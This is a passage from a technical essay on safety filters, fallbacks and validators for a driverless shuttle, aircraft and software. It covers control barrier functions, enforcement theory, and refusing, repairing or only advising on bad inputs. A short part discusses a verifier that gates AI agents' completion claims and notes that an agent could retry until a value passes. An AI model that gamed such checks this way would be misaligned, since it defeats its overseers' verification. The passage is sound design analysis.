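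A well-designed filter accepts an action only if the fallback will still work afterwards. If the fallback works at the start, it will still work after each accepted action, so it will be available whenever the filter rejects the next one.

The monitor therefore has to check whether the system can stay safe, as well as whether it is safe now. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but no action can prevent the crash. The paper distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule at that moment, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules.

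The fallback also has to end in a condition the system can maintain. A ground vehicle can usually stop, while an aeroplane may have to circle and a spacecraft may need a safe orbit. Where a vehicle stops matters too, since a shuttle bus shouldn't stop on a railway crossing.

### When the shuttle has to start braking

The shuttle's fallback is to brake at 6 m/s² until it stops. From 15 m/s, that takes

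15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 18.75 m.

If 0.2 seconds pass between the decision and the start of braking, the shuttle travels another 3 m. If the true gap may be 1.5 m shorter than the measured one, the total is

18.75 + 3 + 1.5 = 23.25 m.

The filter must therefore reject the action "keep driving" before the measured gap falls below 23.25 m. Readings arrive every 50 milliseconds, so the filter must also allow for the 0.75 m by which the gap shrinks between readings. At a measured gap of 23.5 m, the shuttle can still stop, but by the next reading the gap will be 22.75 m, which is too short. The filter should start braking once the measured gap falls below 24 m.

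| Closing speed | Braking distance | Delay | Range error | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.1 m | 1 m | 1.5 m | 4.6 m |
| 10 m/s | 8.3 m | 2 m | 1.5 m | 11.8 m |
| 15 m/s | 18.75 m | 3 m | 1.5 m | 23.25 m |
| 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 4 m | 1.5 m | 38.8 m |

Time spent on checking adds to the delay, so a persistence check that waits for three suspect readings adds another 1.5 m.

The calculation also assumes that the brakes work as expected. If a wet road halves the braking rate, the shuttle needs 42 m to stop. It can stop within 23.25 m only at about 10.8 m/s (39 km/h) or less, so it has to slow down when the rain starts, before it meets an obstacle.

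### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture lets a complicated controller run a system while a simpler one stands by. The complicated, or primary, controller might be a neural network that engineers cannot fully verify. In each control cycle:

1. The primary controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. If the backup controller could keep the system safe from that state, the action goes ahead.
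4. Otherwise, the system switches to the backup controller.

Engineers can concentrate their verification on the monitor, the switch and the backup controller, and they don't have to repeat it when they update the primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues caution that designers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

The main example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, where the primary controller is the pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds. The pilot could not respond to the cockpit warning or the instructor's radio calls. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

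The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre. Engineers could verify it beforehand, and pilots trusted it partly because it matched their training.

Auto GCAS's requirements put preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. One told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so, and they would then lose its protection. To find an acceptable trigger point, a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, and they count any recovery that starts earlier as a nuisance.

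### Correcting an action with a control barrier function

Switching can be abrupt. A shuttle that is always either driving normally or braking at full force would be unpleasant to ride in. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections, because it gives a condition that every action has to satisfy:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

For the shuttle, the symbols have these meanings:

- x is the state, which consists of the gap d and the closing speed v.
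- u is the action, here the braking rate in m/s².
- h(x) is the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The shuttle's margin is the gap minus the braking distance, d − v²/12.
- L_f h(x) is the rate at which the margin changes without braking. This is −v, or −15 m/s at the shuttle's speed.
- L_g h(x)u is the effect of braking on that rate. It equals (v/6)u, or 2.5u at 15 m/s.
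- α(h(x)) is the fastest rate at which the margin may shrink. It is zero at the edge of the safe set and grows with the margin. A simple choice is α(h) = h, which allows a margin of 10 m to shrink by at most 10 m/s.

At 15 m/s the condition becomes −15 + 2.5u + h ≥ 0, so the braking rate must be at least 6 − 0.4h.

| Gap | Margin h | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 33.75 m | 15 m | None |
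| 28.75 m | 10 m | 2 m/s² |
| 23.75 m | 5 m | 4 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | 0 m | 6 m/s² |

These figures leave out the delay and the range error, which would add 4.5 m to every gap.

The filter usually picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one. At a gap of 28.75 m, a proposal to brake at 3 m/s² passes unchanged, while one to brake at 1 m/s² becomes 2 m/s². The ride is smoother than with a switch, but the filter intervenes earlier. Using α(h) = 2h instead would let the shuttle hold its speed until the gap was 26.25 m, but it would then have to brake more sharply.

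Choosing h is the hard part. Suppose an engineer defined the margin as "the gap minus 2 m". Braking changes the speed immediately but the gap only later, so L_g h(x) would be zero and the condition would be −15 + h ≥ 0. At gaps of 17 m or more, the filter would accept any action, including not braking. Below 17 m, no action would satisfy the condition, and the shuttle would already be too close to stop. A function is a control barrier function only if there is always an action within the system's physical limits that satisfies the condition, so this margin does not qualify.

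### Simulating the backup manoeuvre

The shuttle's safe set has a simple formula because the shuttle only brakes in a straight line. Such a formula may be impractical to find for a vehicle that steers among moving obstacles. The filter can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that the manoeuvre breaks no rule and ends somewhere the vehicle can stay safe.

In this approach, if the backup controller can't find a new safe manoeuvre, the system can carry out the last saved manoeuvre that passed the check, as Hobbs and colleagues explain. Longer manoeuvres are riskier to rely on, because prediction errors can grow with time.

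Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three filters of this kind:

- **Backup CBF** simulates an immediate switch to the backup manoeuvre and uses the result to build control barrier conditions. It then makes the smallest correction that satisfies them.
- **Model predictive shielding** checks whether the vehicle could follow its normal controller until the next update and then switch safely. If it couldn't, the vehicle switches now.
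- **gatekeeper** tries many switching times and looks for the latest safe one. The normal controller continues if any of them works.

Wherever model predictive shielding leaves the normal controller alone, gatekeeper provably does too, because it also tries the one switching time that model predictive shielding checks. The proven result for Backup CBF is weaker: gatekeeper leaves the controller alone at any state where Backup CBF would do so both there and at all nearby states in its safe set. This excludes states at the edge of the region where Backup CBF leaves the controller alone. The result also assumes that gatekeeper can switch after an arbitrarily short time, whereas the working version tries only multiples of its update interval.

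These proofs compare the filters at the same state. They don't show how often each filter intervenes on a journey, because different interventions take the vehicle to different places. To measure that, Kim and colleagues ran simulations from five random starting conditions for each task. The table shows the share of time that each filter left the normal controller unchanged.

| Task | Backup CBF | Model predictive shielding | gatekeeper |
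|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a hallway | 28.8 percent | 55.3 percent | 87.5 percent |
| Car on a highway | 60.8 percent | 67.5 percent | 100 percent |

In the hallway, an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through, but the robot could shelter in a side pocket. With gatekeeper, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass once and then reached its goal, whereas with the other two filters it kept retreating to the pocket and never arrived. On the highway, all three filters let the car finish, but the other two made it change lanes unnecessarily.

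The advantage depends on looking far enough ahead, on an accurate model and on a good backup manoeuvre. Looking further ahead takes more computation, although running the simulations in parallel cut gatekeeper's average computation time in the hallway example from 10.9 to 1.3 milliseconds.

gatekeeper has a drawback for a system that may reject its inputs. It can let the vehicle enter a state where an immediate switch would be unsafe, as long as a later one would be safe. That is reasonable if the filter can choose when to switch. A failed sensor may force a switch at once, so designers who need the fallback for lost readings should also require it to work immediately.

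### Turning estimation error into a margin

Like any check on actions, a safety filter relies on inputs that may be wrong. The 1.5 m allowance in the stopping calculation is a simple defence that makes the system act as if the largest possible error had occurred.

In more complicated systems, it is harder to work out how an error affects safety. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) sorts existing methods into two groups. Point-based methods check the estimated state and add a margin to the safety condition, but they tend to allow collisions as errors grow. Set-based methods look for an action that is safe in every state the error bound allows, which can make them too cautious. For example, if a pillar stands ahead and the robot might be slightly to the left or right of it, no single steering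 direction is safe from both positions.

Rober and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their filter uses the worst case for how the safety margin would change on its own, but the estimated state for the effect of steering or braking. They then train a neural network to calculate a less cautious margin. On a four-legged robot, the version using the network avoided obstacles despite position errors that caused collisions with a standard filter, but it has no formal safety guarantee.

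In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) developed a point-based method with two levels of protection. If the estimation error is small enough, the system stays within the original safe set. If the error is larger but within a second limit, the system stays within an enlarged set. Whether the enlarged set is acceptable depends on where the designers drew the original boundary. A shuttle can safely cross the boundary by 1 m if it was drawn 2 m in front of an obstacle, but will crash if it was drawn at the obstacle itself.

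In a simulation, Nanayakkara and colleagues gave a robot in a corridor estimates that made it seem safer than it was. An ordinary filter let the robot cross the boundary even at an error of 0.1, while their filter kept it inside up to a larger error. With the strongest settings, though, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and didn't attempt its planned route. Engineers can build Nanayakkara's filter without knowing the size of the error, but they need a bound on the error to know which guarantee applies. The filter is also guaranteed to be available only when the controls have no physical limits, and brakes always have such limits.

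van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, account for limited controls by simulating a backup manoeuvre from the estimated state and drawing a tube around the simulated path. The tube is wide enough to contain the true path. If the whole tube is safe and ends inside a safe region, so does the true path.

Their general formula for the width of the tube is

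starting error × e^(Lt),

where t is the time since the manoeuvre began and L limits how fast errors can grow in the model. This can be very cautious. Suppose the shuttle's estimate may be wrong by 0.5 m in the gap and 0.5 m/s in the closing speed. Over the 2.5 seconds it takes to brake, the error in the gap can reach

0.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.75 m.

For the same simple model, L is 1 per second and the general formula gives 8.6 m. Designers should therefore calculate the tube from their vehicle's own equations where they can.

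### When the bound is wrong

All these guarantees depend on the error bound. Suppose the shuttle's range error is 3 m instead of the assumed 1.5 m. It starts to respond at a measured gap of 23.25 m, but the true gap is 20.25 m. After the 0.2-second delay, 17.25 m remain, and the shuttle hits the obstacle at about 4.2 m/s (15 km/h).

Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that an older point-based method provides no guarantee if engineers design it for a smaller error than the real one. Their own method degrades more gradually, but only up to a further limit.

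The shuttle can test its error bound while it drives. If two sensors are each within 1.5 m of the true gap, their readings can't differ by more than 3 m. A larger difference proves that the bound is wrong for at least one of them, and the shuttle should then use a larger margin or slow down. This test won't detect an error that both sensors share.

### When no reading is left

If every gap reading is missing or rejected, the shuttle can continue on a prediction for a short time. It has to start braking when the predicted gap reaches 23.25 m or when the prediction expires, whichever comes first. In the earlier example, the prediction expired after about 0.54 seconds.

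| Last measured gap | Time until the gap reaches 23.25 m | Start braking after |
|---|---|---|
| 24 m | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| 30 m | 0.45 s | 0.45 s |
| 40 m | 1.12 s | 0.54 s |
| 60 m | 2.45 s | 0.54 s |

The braking must not depend on the lost readings, because a fallback that needs the radar to choose how hard to brake would fail whenever the radar did. Braking at a fixed rate needs only the wheels and brakes, and the shuttle can stop within the stretch of road it last measured as clear. A shorter deadline is still wise near crossings, where a pedestrian may step out.

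Van Wijk and colleagues explicitly state a related assumption. Their backup manoeuvre runs for a fixed time without new measurements, after which they assume that estimates with a known error limit are available again. Permanent sensor loss would break that assumption for a vehicle that has to keep flying, while a shuttle that has stopped with its brakes on can wait.

Auto GCAS switches itself off when an input fails. Its requirements forbid an automatic recovery while a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a wrong attitude reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Switching off is reasonable when a conscious pilot is flying, but a driverless shuttle has no pilot to rely on, so it needs a manoeuvre that works without the failed input.

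### Handing cases to people

Outside vehicles, the most common fallback is to send the rejected case to a person. That works only if enough people are available. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day, rejects 5 percent of them, and each review takes six minutes:

10,000 × 0.05 × 6 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 hours.

If each reviewer can spend six hours a day on cases, the system needs nine reviewers. With 40 hours of review time a day, the backlog grows by 100 cases daily and equals a full day's referrals after five days.

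Cases may wait a long time even when reviewers have enough total hours, because cases arrive unevenly. Suppose one reviewer receives an average of nine cases an hour at random times, and each takes exactly six minutes. The reviewer is busy 90 percent of the time, and the average case waits 27 minutes. If review times also vary, following an exponential distribution with a mean of six minutes, the average wait is 54 minutes.

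Designers can take reviewers' capacity into account when they set the rejection threshold. If 40 hours of review time covers at most 4 percent of cases, but the costs of errors call for rejecting 5 percent, the system's owners can hire more reviewers, let the remaining cases wait, or process fewer cases. If they instead lower the threshold until reviewers can keep up, the system will accept predictions that should be rejected. Learning to defer includes a cost for consulting an expert, but a fixed cost per case doesn't account for the queue growing with each referral.

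A fault can also make the rejection rate jump. If a change in the input format made the validator reject all 10,000 cases, reviewing them would take 1,000 hours, and the few that need judgement would be hard to find. The system needs a limit on the rejection rate above which it alerts an engineer instead of sending each case to a reviewer. Each case also needs a safe default that applies if nobody reviews it in time. How long a case can wait depends on the application, since a bank can usually hold a payment overnight but a hospital alarm can't wait in a queue.

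### Taking over a moving vehicle

When a person has to take over a moving vehicle, the time available is much shorter. At 15 m/s, every second before the person responds uses 15 m of road. A person who takes five seconds uses 75 m, and the shuttle would have to ask while the gap was still at least

75 + 23.25 = 98.25 m,

if the person's response were then to brake.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping in cars, normally allows a driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre. At 15 m/s, the shuttle travels 150 m in that time, which is the largest gap its input contract permits, so an obstacle that appears at 60 m leaves no time for a handover.

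The person therefore can't be the shuttle's only fallback. The shuttle must keep itself safe until someone responds, and stay safe if nobody does, as on the F-16 with the unconscious pilot. If the shuttle relies on a remote operator, it is usually better for it to stop before asking for help, so that the operator can study the scene without time pressure. However, a stopped shuttle may obstruct traffic.

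### Returning to normal operation

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched filters from unlatched ones. An unlatched filter returns control as soon as the reason for the intervention has gone, while a latched filter keeps control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the system reaching a particular state or a person giving approval. Auto GCAS latches temporarily, holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

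Unlatched switching can cause chatter, where control passes rapidly back and forth. Suppose the shuttle follows a slow vehicle at a gap close to its switching limit. Noise puts some readings above the limit and others below it, so the shuttle keeps applying and releasing its brakes. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using different limits for entering and leaving the fallback. The shuttle might start braking when the gap falls below 24 m and resume normal driving only when it exceeds 30 m, with both limits adjusted for speed.

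The release condition should depend on why the input was rejected. After one late message, the next valid reading may be enough. After a sensor fault, the shuttle might require one second of valid readings (20 in a row) and agreement with another sensor. If the sensor has failed three times that day, a technician should inspect it before the shuttle uses it again, because restarting the software clears the alarm without fixing a physical fault such as a loose cable.

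### One flight plan that stopped two systems

The UK's air traffic failure of August 2023 shows how a cautious response can do more damage than the input that triggered it. According to NATS's official investigation, its software received a flight plan from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, whose system had already accepted it. The NATS software had to extract the part of the route that crossed the UK. Because it confused two waypoints that shared a name, the aircraft seemed to leave UK airspace before entering it.

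The primary system raised a critical error and disconnected itself to avoid passing wrong data to controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan with the same logic, and also disconnected itself. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

There was good reason for caution, since a controller who relies on a wrong route may put two aircraft on conflicting paths. But only one plan was in doubt, and NATS said the software had processed more than 15 million plans without this problem. If the software had sent that plan to a person and continued with the next one, the person would have had one route to work out by hand.

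Controllers could fall back on about four hours of stored flight data, so air traffic didn't have to stop at once, but the repair took longer than that. According to the 2024 independent review for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, this was partly because an engineer had to travel to the site for a full restart. More than 700,000 passengers were affected.

The remedies NATS listed included a filter to keep flight plans with the same features from reaching the software. The filter prevents a repeat of the known fault, but protecting against unknown faults requires the software to keep running when it receives any plan it can't process.

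### Two identical units on Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, after both of the inertial reference units that measured its movement and orientation shut down. The units had identical hardware and software, and one served as a backup for the other. The official inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, explained the failure in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The software came from Ariane 4. One of its calculations converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large. The conversion failed, and the unit followed its specification by reporting a fault and shutting down its processor. The main computer couldn't switch to the backup unit because that unit had shut down for the same reason 72 milliseconds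 earlier.

The failed unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

The designers had planned for random hardware faults. If one unit breaks at random, it makes sense to shut it down and use the other. But if an input triggers a software fault, identical units that receive nearly the same input will fail at almost the same time.

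The calculation that failed was part of a procedure for aligning the unit before launch, and it served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The software could have capped the number at 32,767 or abandoned that calculation, and the unit could have kept measuring the rocket's orientation.

The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best available data. This advice needs qualifying, because Schiaparelli crashed after its software kept using a badly wrong estimate. A best-effort value needs to be marked as such, just as a substituted value does, and a fault report should have a format that no other component can interpret as data.

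### Setting aside one input or stopping the service

In both failures, the software could not handle one value or message and shut down everything else as well. The alternative is to quarantine the input, setting it aside for later examination while the rest of the system continues. Quarantine is the better default when inputs are largely independent, as flight plans are during processing.

| What the system observes | Suitable response |
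|---|---|
| One input fails and others still pass | Quarantine the input and alert a person |
| Many inputs from one source fail | Quarantine the source and use another |
| Inputs from unrelated sources fail together | Suspect the validator or shared data, and use a fallback |
| Shared records may be corrupt | Stop automatic processing and restore the records |

Quarantine can be dangerous if the input describes something that will happen anyway. An aircraft can still fly after the system quarantines its flight plan, so controllers must know that the plan is missing from their data. Likewise, if the shuttle quarantines an obstacle report, it should slow down until another reading shows whether the road is clear.

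The system must also be able to quarantine an input that crashes the validator before the validator can return a verdict. One way is to write the input's identifier to permanent storage before processing the input, then mark it as finished afterwards. If the software crashes, the backup reads the record, finds the unfinished input and sets it aside before starting on the next one. Without this record, a restart may not help, because the same input may still be first in the queue.

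## Whether a validator must be able to reject

Quarantine, fallbacks and human review all presuppose a validator that can refuse something. Whether a validator must have that ability is really three questions:

1. Must it be able to return a negative verdict?
2. Must that verdict bind the system, so that the input can't take effect as submitted?
3. Must the system then stop?

When a radar reading is too old, a shuttle's validator might log a warning, replace the reading with a prediction, or stop the shuttle. All three designs require the validator to be able to mark the reading as invalid. The braking software can ignore a warning but must use a replacement, and neither stops the shuttle.

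### A check that always accepts

Suppose that a share b of inputs is bad. The share of accepted inputs that are bad is then

b × P(accept | bad) ÷ [b × P(accept | bad) + (1 − b) × P(accept | good)],

where P(accept | bad) is the probability that the check accepts a bad input. If the check always accepts, both probabilities are 1 and the result is b. Software that receives a "pass" knows no more about the input than it did before.

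To be informative, a check must not only be able to reject inputs but also refuse bad ones more often than good ones. A check that refused 2 percent of inputs at random would accept good and bad ones at the same rate, so the two probabilities would cancel and the result would again be b.

Now suppose that 1 percent of inputs are bad, and that a check catches 90 percent of them while refusing 1 percent of the good ones. Out of 10,000 inputs:

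| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Good | 9,801 | 99 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,811 | 189 | 10,000 |

Only 0.10 percent of the accepted inputs are bad, about a tenth of the share among all inputs. Of the rejected inputs, 48 percent are bad and 52 percent were rejected by mistake. If only 1 input in 10,000 were bad, fewer than 1 in 100 rejections would be correct. A rejection is useful evidence that an input is bad, but these figures suggest that a system shouldn't stop every time it gets one.

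A validator that can return only "pass" or "undetermined" is still informative if it returns "undetermined" more often for bad inputs than for good ones. For this purpose, "undetermined" counts as a negative verdict.

A validator with a high acceptance rate may still be able to reject inputs. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a verifier that decides whether AI agents have finished a task. It accepted 1,791 of the 1,800 claims with a recorded outcome, or 99.5 percent. Nearly all 1,800 claims came from synthetic or other non-production runs, but the verifier blocked eight of the 17 that came from production. The released records don't include the reasons for those blocks, so they show that the verifier can refuse a claim but not that it refuses the right ones. Testing it with deliberately bad inputs would provide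 better evidence.

### Monitors that can only halt

Enforcement theory, a branch of computer science, studies which rules a monitor can make a running program obey. It helps answer the second and third questions because it classifies monitors by how they can respond to a violation.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that watch each step a program is about to take and terminate the program if that step would break a rule. One of its examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state, where it permits everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a "file read" state, which has no permitted transition for sending a message. If the program then tries to send one, the monitor terminates the program before the message is sent.

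Schneider showed that monitors of this type can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and any violation must show up after a finite number of steps and cannot be undone later. The rule about messages is a safety property, but a rule that every paying customer eventually gets served is not, because a customer who is still waiting may be served later. A monitor can stop a seller from doing anything else before serving a customer who has paid, but the seller can still do nothing.

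A monitor that can only terminate the program also can't enforce some safety properties. For example, it can't enforce a rule that nobody may wait more than 10 seconds for a resource, because time keeps passing after the program stops and the person is still waiting. It can enforce a limit of 10 program steps, since a terminated program takes no more steps.

The shuttle must follow rules of the first kind, such as "start braking within 0.2 seconds of detecting an obstacle". Terminating the braking software would leave the shuttle moving at 15 m/s. Anyone who says a system should stop after a rejection therefore has to specify whether the program or the vehicle stops.

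Schneider also considered having the monitor tell a program that its step was unacceptable, so that the program could try another. This option would not let monitors enforce any more rules. If they had to use it instead of halting the program, they could enforce fewer, because under some rules a program can reach a point where every possible next step is a violation. This is a reason to keep a halt available wherever halting is safe.

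### Monitors that can drop or add actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) covers several kinds of monitor, some of which can do more than halt a program. Truncation automata can only halt it, much like Schneider's monitors. Suppression automata can also drop single actions, insertion automata can also add actions, and edit automata can do both.

A monitor can be judged by two criteria. Soundness means that everything the monitor lets through obeys the rule. Transparency means that the monitor preserves the meaning of behaviour that already obeyed the rule. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that lets nothing through is sound for every rule. Such a monitor is as uninformative as one that always accepts, because the share of bad inputs among those it rejects is b, the same as their share among all inputs.

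In one example, customers at a market must pay for the apples they take. When a customer takes three apples, the edit automaton holds that action back. If payment for three follows, the automaton releases both actions together. If the customer does something else, it issues a warning and cancels the transaction. A monitor that could only halt would have to decide as soon as the customer reached for the apples, so it would either stop honest customers who were about to pay or let thieves take the apples.

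The same method works for any rule about a finite sequence of actions. The automaton withholds the actions until the sequence obeys the rule, then releases them. This requires the ability to delay actions. Ligatti and colleagues also considered monitors that must pass on each action of a valid sequence before seeing the next one. If the program can attempt actions in any order, all four types of monitor can then enforce exactly the safety properties, so the ability to drop or add actions doesn't let a monitor enforce any more rules.

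A bank can often hold a payment until an approval arrives, so an edit automaton suits this use. The shuttle can't delay a braking command until later readings show whether braking was necessary.

### Enforcers that can neither block nor delay

Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, designed monitors for programs that never finish. In every cycle, such a program reads its inputs, computes and produces its outputs. Because halting or delaying it is not feasible, the enforcer may only edit. It edits the inputs before the program runs and the outputs afterwards. The main requirements are:

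- **Soundness:** the sequence of events that the enforcer releases always obeys the property.
- **Transparency:** if an event is acceptable after what the enforcer has already released, the enforcer leaves it unchanged.
- **Instantaneity:** the enforcer releases exactly one event for each event it receives, immediately.

The enforcer also cannot take back anything it has released.

In the paper's example, inputs A and B may not occur together, and neither may input B and output R. If A and B arrive together, the enforcer must remove at least one of them. Suppose it removes only A, and the program responds with R. The enforcer then has to remove R as well, because R may not occur with B. If it had removed only B, R could have stayed.

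The basic algorithm chooses among acceptable edits at random. Designers can make it predictable by fixing the choices in advance, but the theory doesn't identify the best edit. Suppose that on the shuttle A means "obstacle ahead" and B means "road clear", and both reports arrive (11). Changing 11 to 10 makes the shuttle brake, 01 lets it drive on, and 00 leaves it with no report. All three edits are sound, although 01 could cause a crash. Designers can't write a preference for 10 over the other edits of 11 into the property, because the property covers only what the enforcer releases and not what it received, so they need a separate ranking of the edits.

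Pinisetty and colleagues prove that a property is enforceable if and only if it has no dead ends, meaning that from every permitted state, at least one combination of input and output leads to another permitted state. Their counterexample allows any first event but no second one. When the second event arrives, the enforcer must release something, and anything it releases violates the property. Designers can sometimes fix such a property by also forbidding the steps that lead to a dead end, as long as some permitted behaviour remains. A safety filter does the same for the shuttle when it preserves the fallback.

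The same study also simulated a pacemaker connected to a faulty heart model. The enforcer kept the pacemaker from receiving signals from the heart's upper and lower chambers at the same moment, and from pacing both at once. It added about 12 percent to the running time. This shows that editing can be fast enough for a small embedded computer, but the test did not measure whether the edited signals led to the right treatment.

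Although these enforcers never block the program, they do reject. The enforcer has to recognise 11 as a violation, and 11 never reaches the program. An edit is a rejection followed by a substitution. The ban on blocking answers only the third question, and leaves the other two answers at "yes":

| Component | Can return a negative verdict | Verdict binds the system | System stops |
|---|---|---|---|
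| Check that always accepts | No | No | No |
| Advisory check | Yes | No | No |
| Synchronous enforcer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Halting monitor | Yes | Yes | The program does |

### The case for strict refusal

Under strict refusal, a system does not carry out a proposed action that fails its check, and does not substitute another. Kang, who writes about evaluating AI agents, argues for this on the grounds that nobody can tell from the results whether a system followed its rules. Two runs may get identical scores even though one broke a rule. If nobody can establish afterwards that every step was permissible, the system has to check each step before taking it. Kang considers strict refusal stronger than shielding, in which a monitor blocks an action and substitutes another.

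The argument for letting a validator reject actions is most persuasive when an action can't be undone and doing nothing is harmless. If an agent proposes to delete a shuttle operator's only backup, rejecting the proposal leaves the backup intact. The validator doesn't have to guess what the agent meant, and investigators don't have to work out which part of a modified action took effect.

A validator can reject a claim without ending the task. In Nguyen and Tran's design, the verifier can read the agents' work but not change it. When it blocks a claim, the task goes into a recovery process with a named owner and a next step, and the agents can submit a new claim later.

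A validator that can only accept or reject values cannot make hidden repairs, but an agent still can by retrying until a value passes, so the log should link every new attempt to the original. Unlike a warning, a refusal takes effect even if nobody reads it. But people who see too many mistaken refusals may demand an override or switch the check off.

Denial of service is a more serious weakness, because anyone who can make inputs fail can prevent the action. The damage depends on how much a single refusal blocks. In the UK's 2023 air traffic failure, one flight plan stopped automatic processing of all flight plans. If the shuttle stopped at the first bad gap reading, an attacker would need to spoil only one. Because it can discard bad readings and rely on a prediction that lasts 0.54 seconds, the attacker has to spoil ten in a row from every sensor. The shuttle then still stops, as it should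 without valid readings.

Strict refusal also works only if the system can do without the input. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties*, point out that a monitor has less control over inputs than outputs, because inputs come from outside. The monitor can refuse an input by hiding the port it would arrive through. But if the program is waiting for that input, it may get stuck, and the monitor may have to insert a default value to free it, which turns the refusal into a repair.

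Kang reports no evaluation of a complete deployed system. The argument about identical scores is sound, but it supports checking before acting and does not show that refusing is better than substituting a safe action.

### The case for repair

Some systems need an output in every cycle. A pacemaker that shut down whenever two signals collided, for example, would leave the patient without support. If a monitor rejects a command to the shuttle's brakes without sending a replacement, the brakes revert to their hardware's default behavior, such as holding the last setting. A substitute command that engineers chose and tested in advance is usually better.

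Repair is easiest to justify when the evidence determines the correct value. An error-correcting code, for example, adds enough extra data to a message for the receiver to restore a single damaged bit. Other repairs only make a value look acceptable. Suppose a faulty radar reports 900 m for an obstacle 20 m away, and the validator reduces this to 150 m, the highest permitted distance. The new value passes the range check but still overstates the distance by 130 m.

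Of the 10,000 inputs, the check flags 189, of which 99 are good. If the validator replaced all 189 with wrong values, the system would use 199 bad inputs, including the 10 that the check missed, compared with 100 if there were no check. Because 99 of the flagged inputs were already good, more than 52 percent of the replacements must be acceptable for the system to do better than it would with no check.

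If the validator hides these repairs, nobody will discover such a problem. Nguyen and Tran warn that if their verifier silently fixed a faulty software patch and then recorded a success, the record would no longer distinguish checking from fixing. The repaired patch would also lack an independent check, since the same component would have produced and approved it. Silent repair also prevents the sender from learning of its mistake, a drawback familiar from the debate over the robustness principle.

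These objections are mainly to repairing inputs without reporting it. A validator can instead record the rejection, keep the original input and pass on a substitute labelled as one. Operators may still ignore a long list of repairs, so the system should limit how many it makes before switching to a fallback.

Repair makes denial of service harder, but an attacker can exploit the repair rule. Suppose the shuttle's enforcer always changes 11 to 01. An attacker can then erase an obstacle report by sending a forged "road clear" whenever a sensor reports an obstacle. If the enforcer always changes 11 to 10 instead, the forged message has no effect on braking. The attacker could still stop the shuttle with a forged obstacle report, so the choice of repair has to depend on whether missing an obstacle is worse than stopping unnecessarily.

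### The case for advisory checks

An advisory check reports its result but lets the input take effect. This makes sense when rejecting a good input does more harm than acting on a bad one. Suppose a passenger presses the shuttle's emergency button, and the request has a slightly outdated timestamp. Count the harm of an unnecessary stop as 1 and that of ignoring a real emergency as 1,000. If the check performs as in the table, making it binding for 10,000 requests would prevent 90 unnecessary stops, a harm of 90, but reject 99 genuine requests, a harm of 99,000. The shuttle should therefore stop and log that the request failed the check.

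More generally, if a share p of a check's rejections is correct, making them binding is worthwhile when

p × cost of acting on a bad input > (1 − p) × cost of refusing a good one,

leaving aside the option of a useful substitute. At p = 48 percent, acting on a bad input has to cost at least 1.1 times as much as refusing a good one.

Nguyen and Tran's verifier ran alongside a second checker that could flag cases but not block them. The checker flagged 518 of 2,044 cases, and only two of those flags counted as correct. If the other 516 were all false alarms, a binding version would have held up 258 sound claims for every bad one it stopped. Blocking would be worthwhile only if accepting a bad claim did more than 258 times as much harm as delaying a sound one, so keeping the checker advisory was reasonable. The 258 figure is rough because the researchers evaluated their own system without an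 independent judge of the outcomes.

Recipients may ignore the warnings. If they ignore all of them, 1 percent of the inputs the system uses will be bad, the same as with no check. If they discard a random half of the flagged inputs, the share is about 0.56 percent. Recipients who can tell correct warnings from false ones will do better, but those who see 258 false alarms for each real problem have good reason to stop reading the warnings. Nguyen and Tran did not measure how people responded to them.

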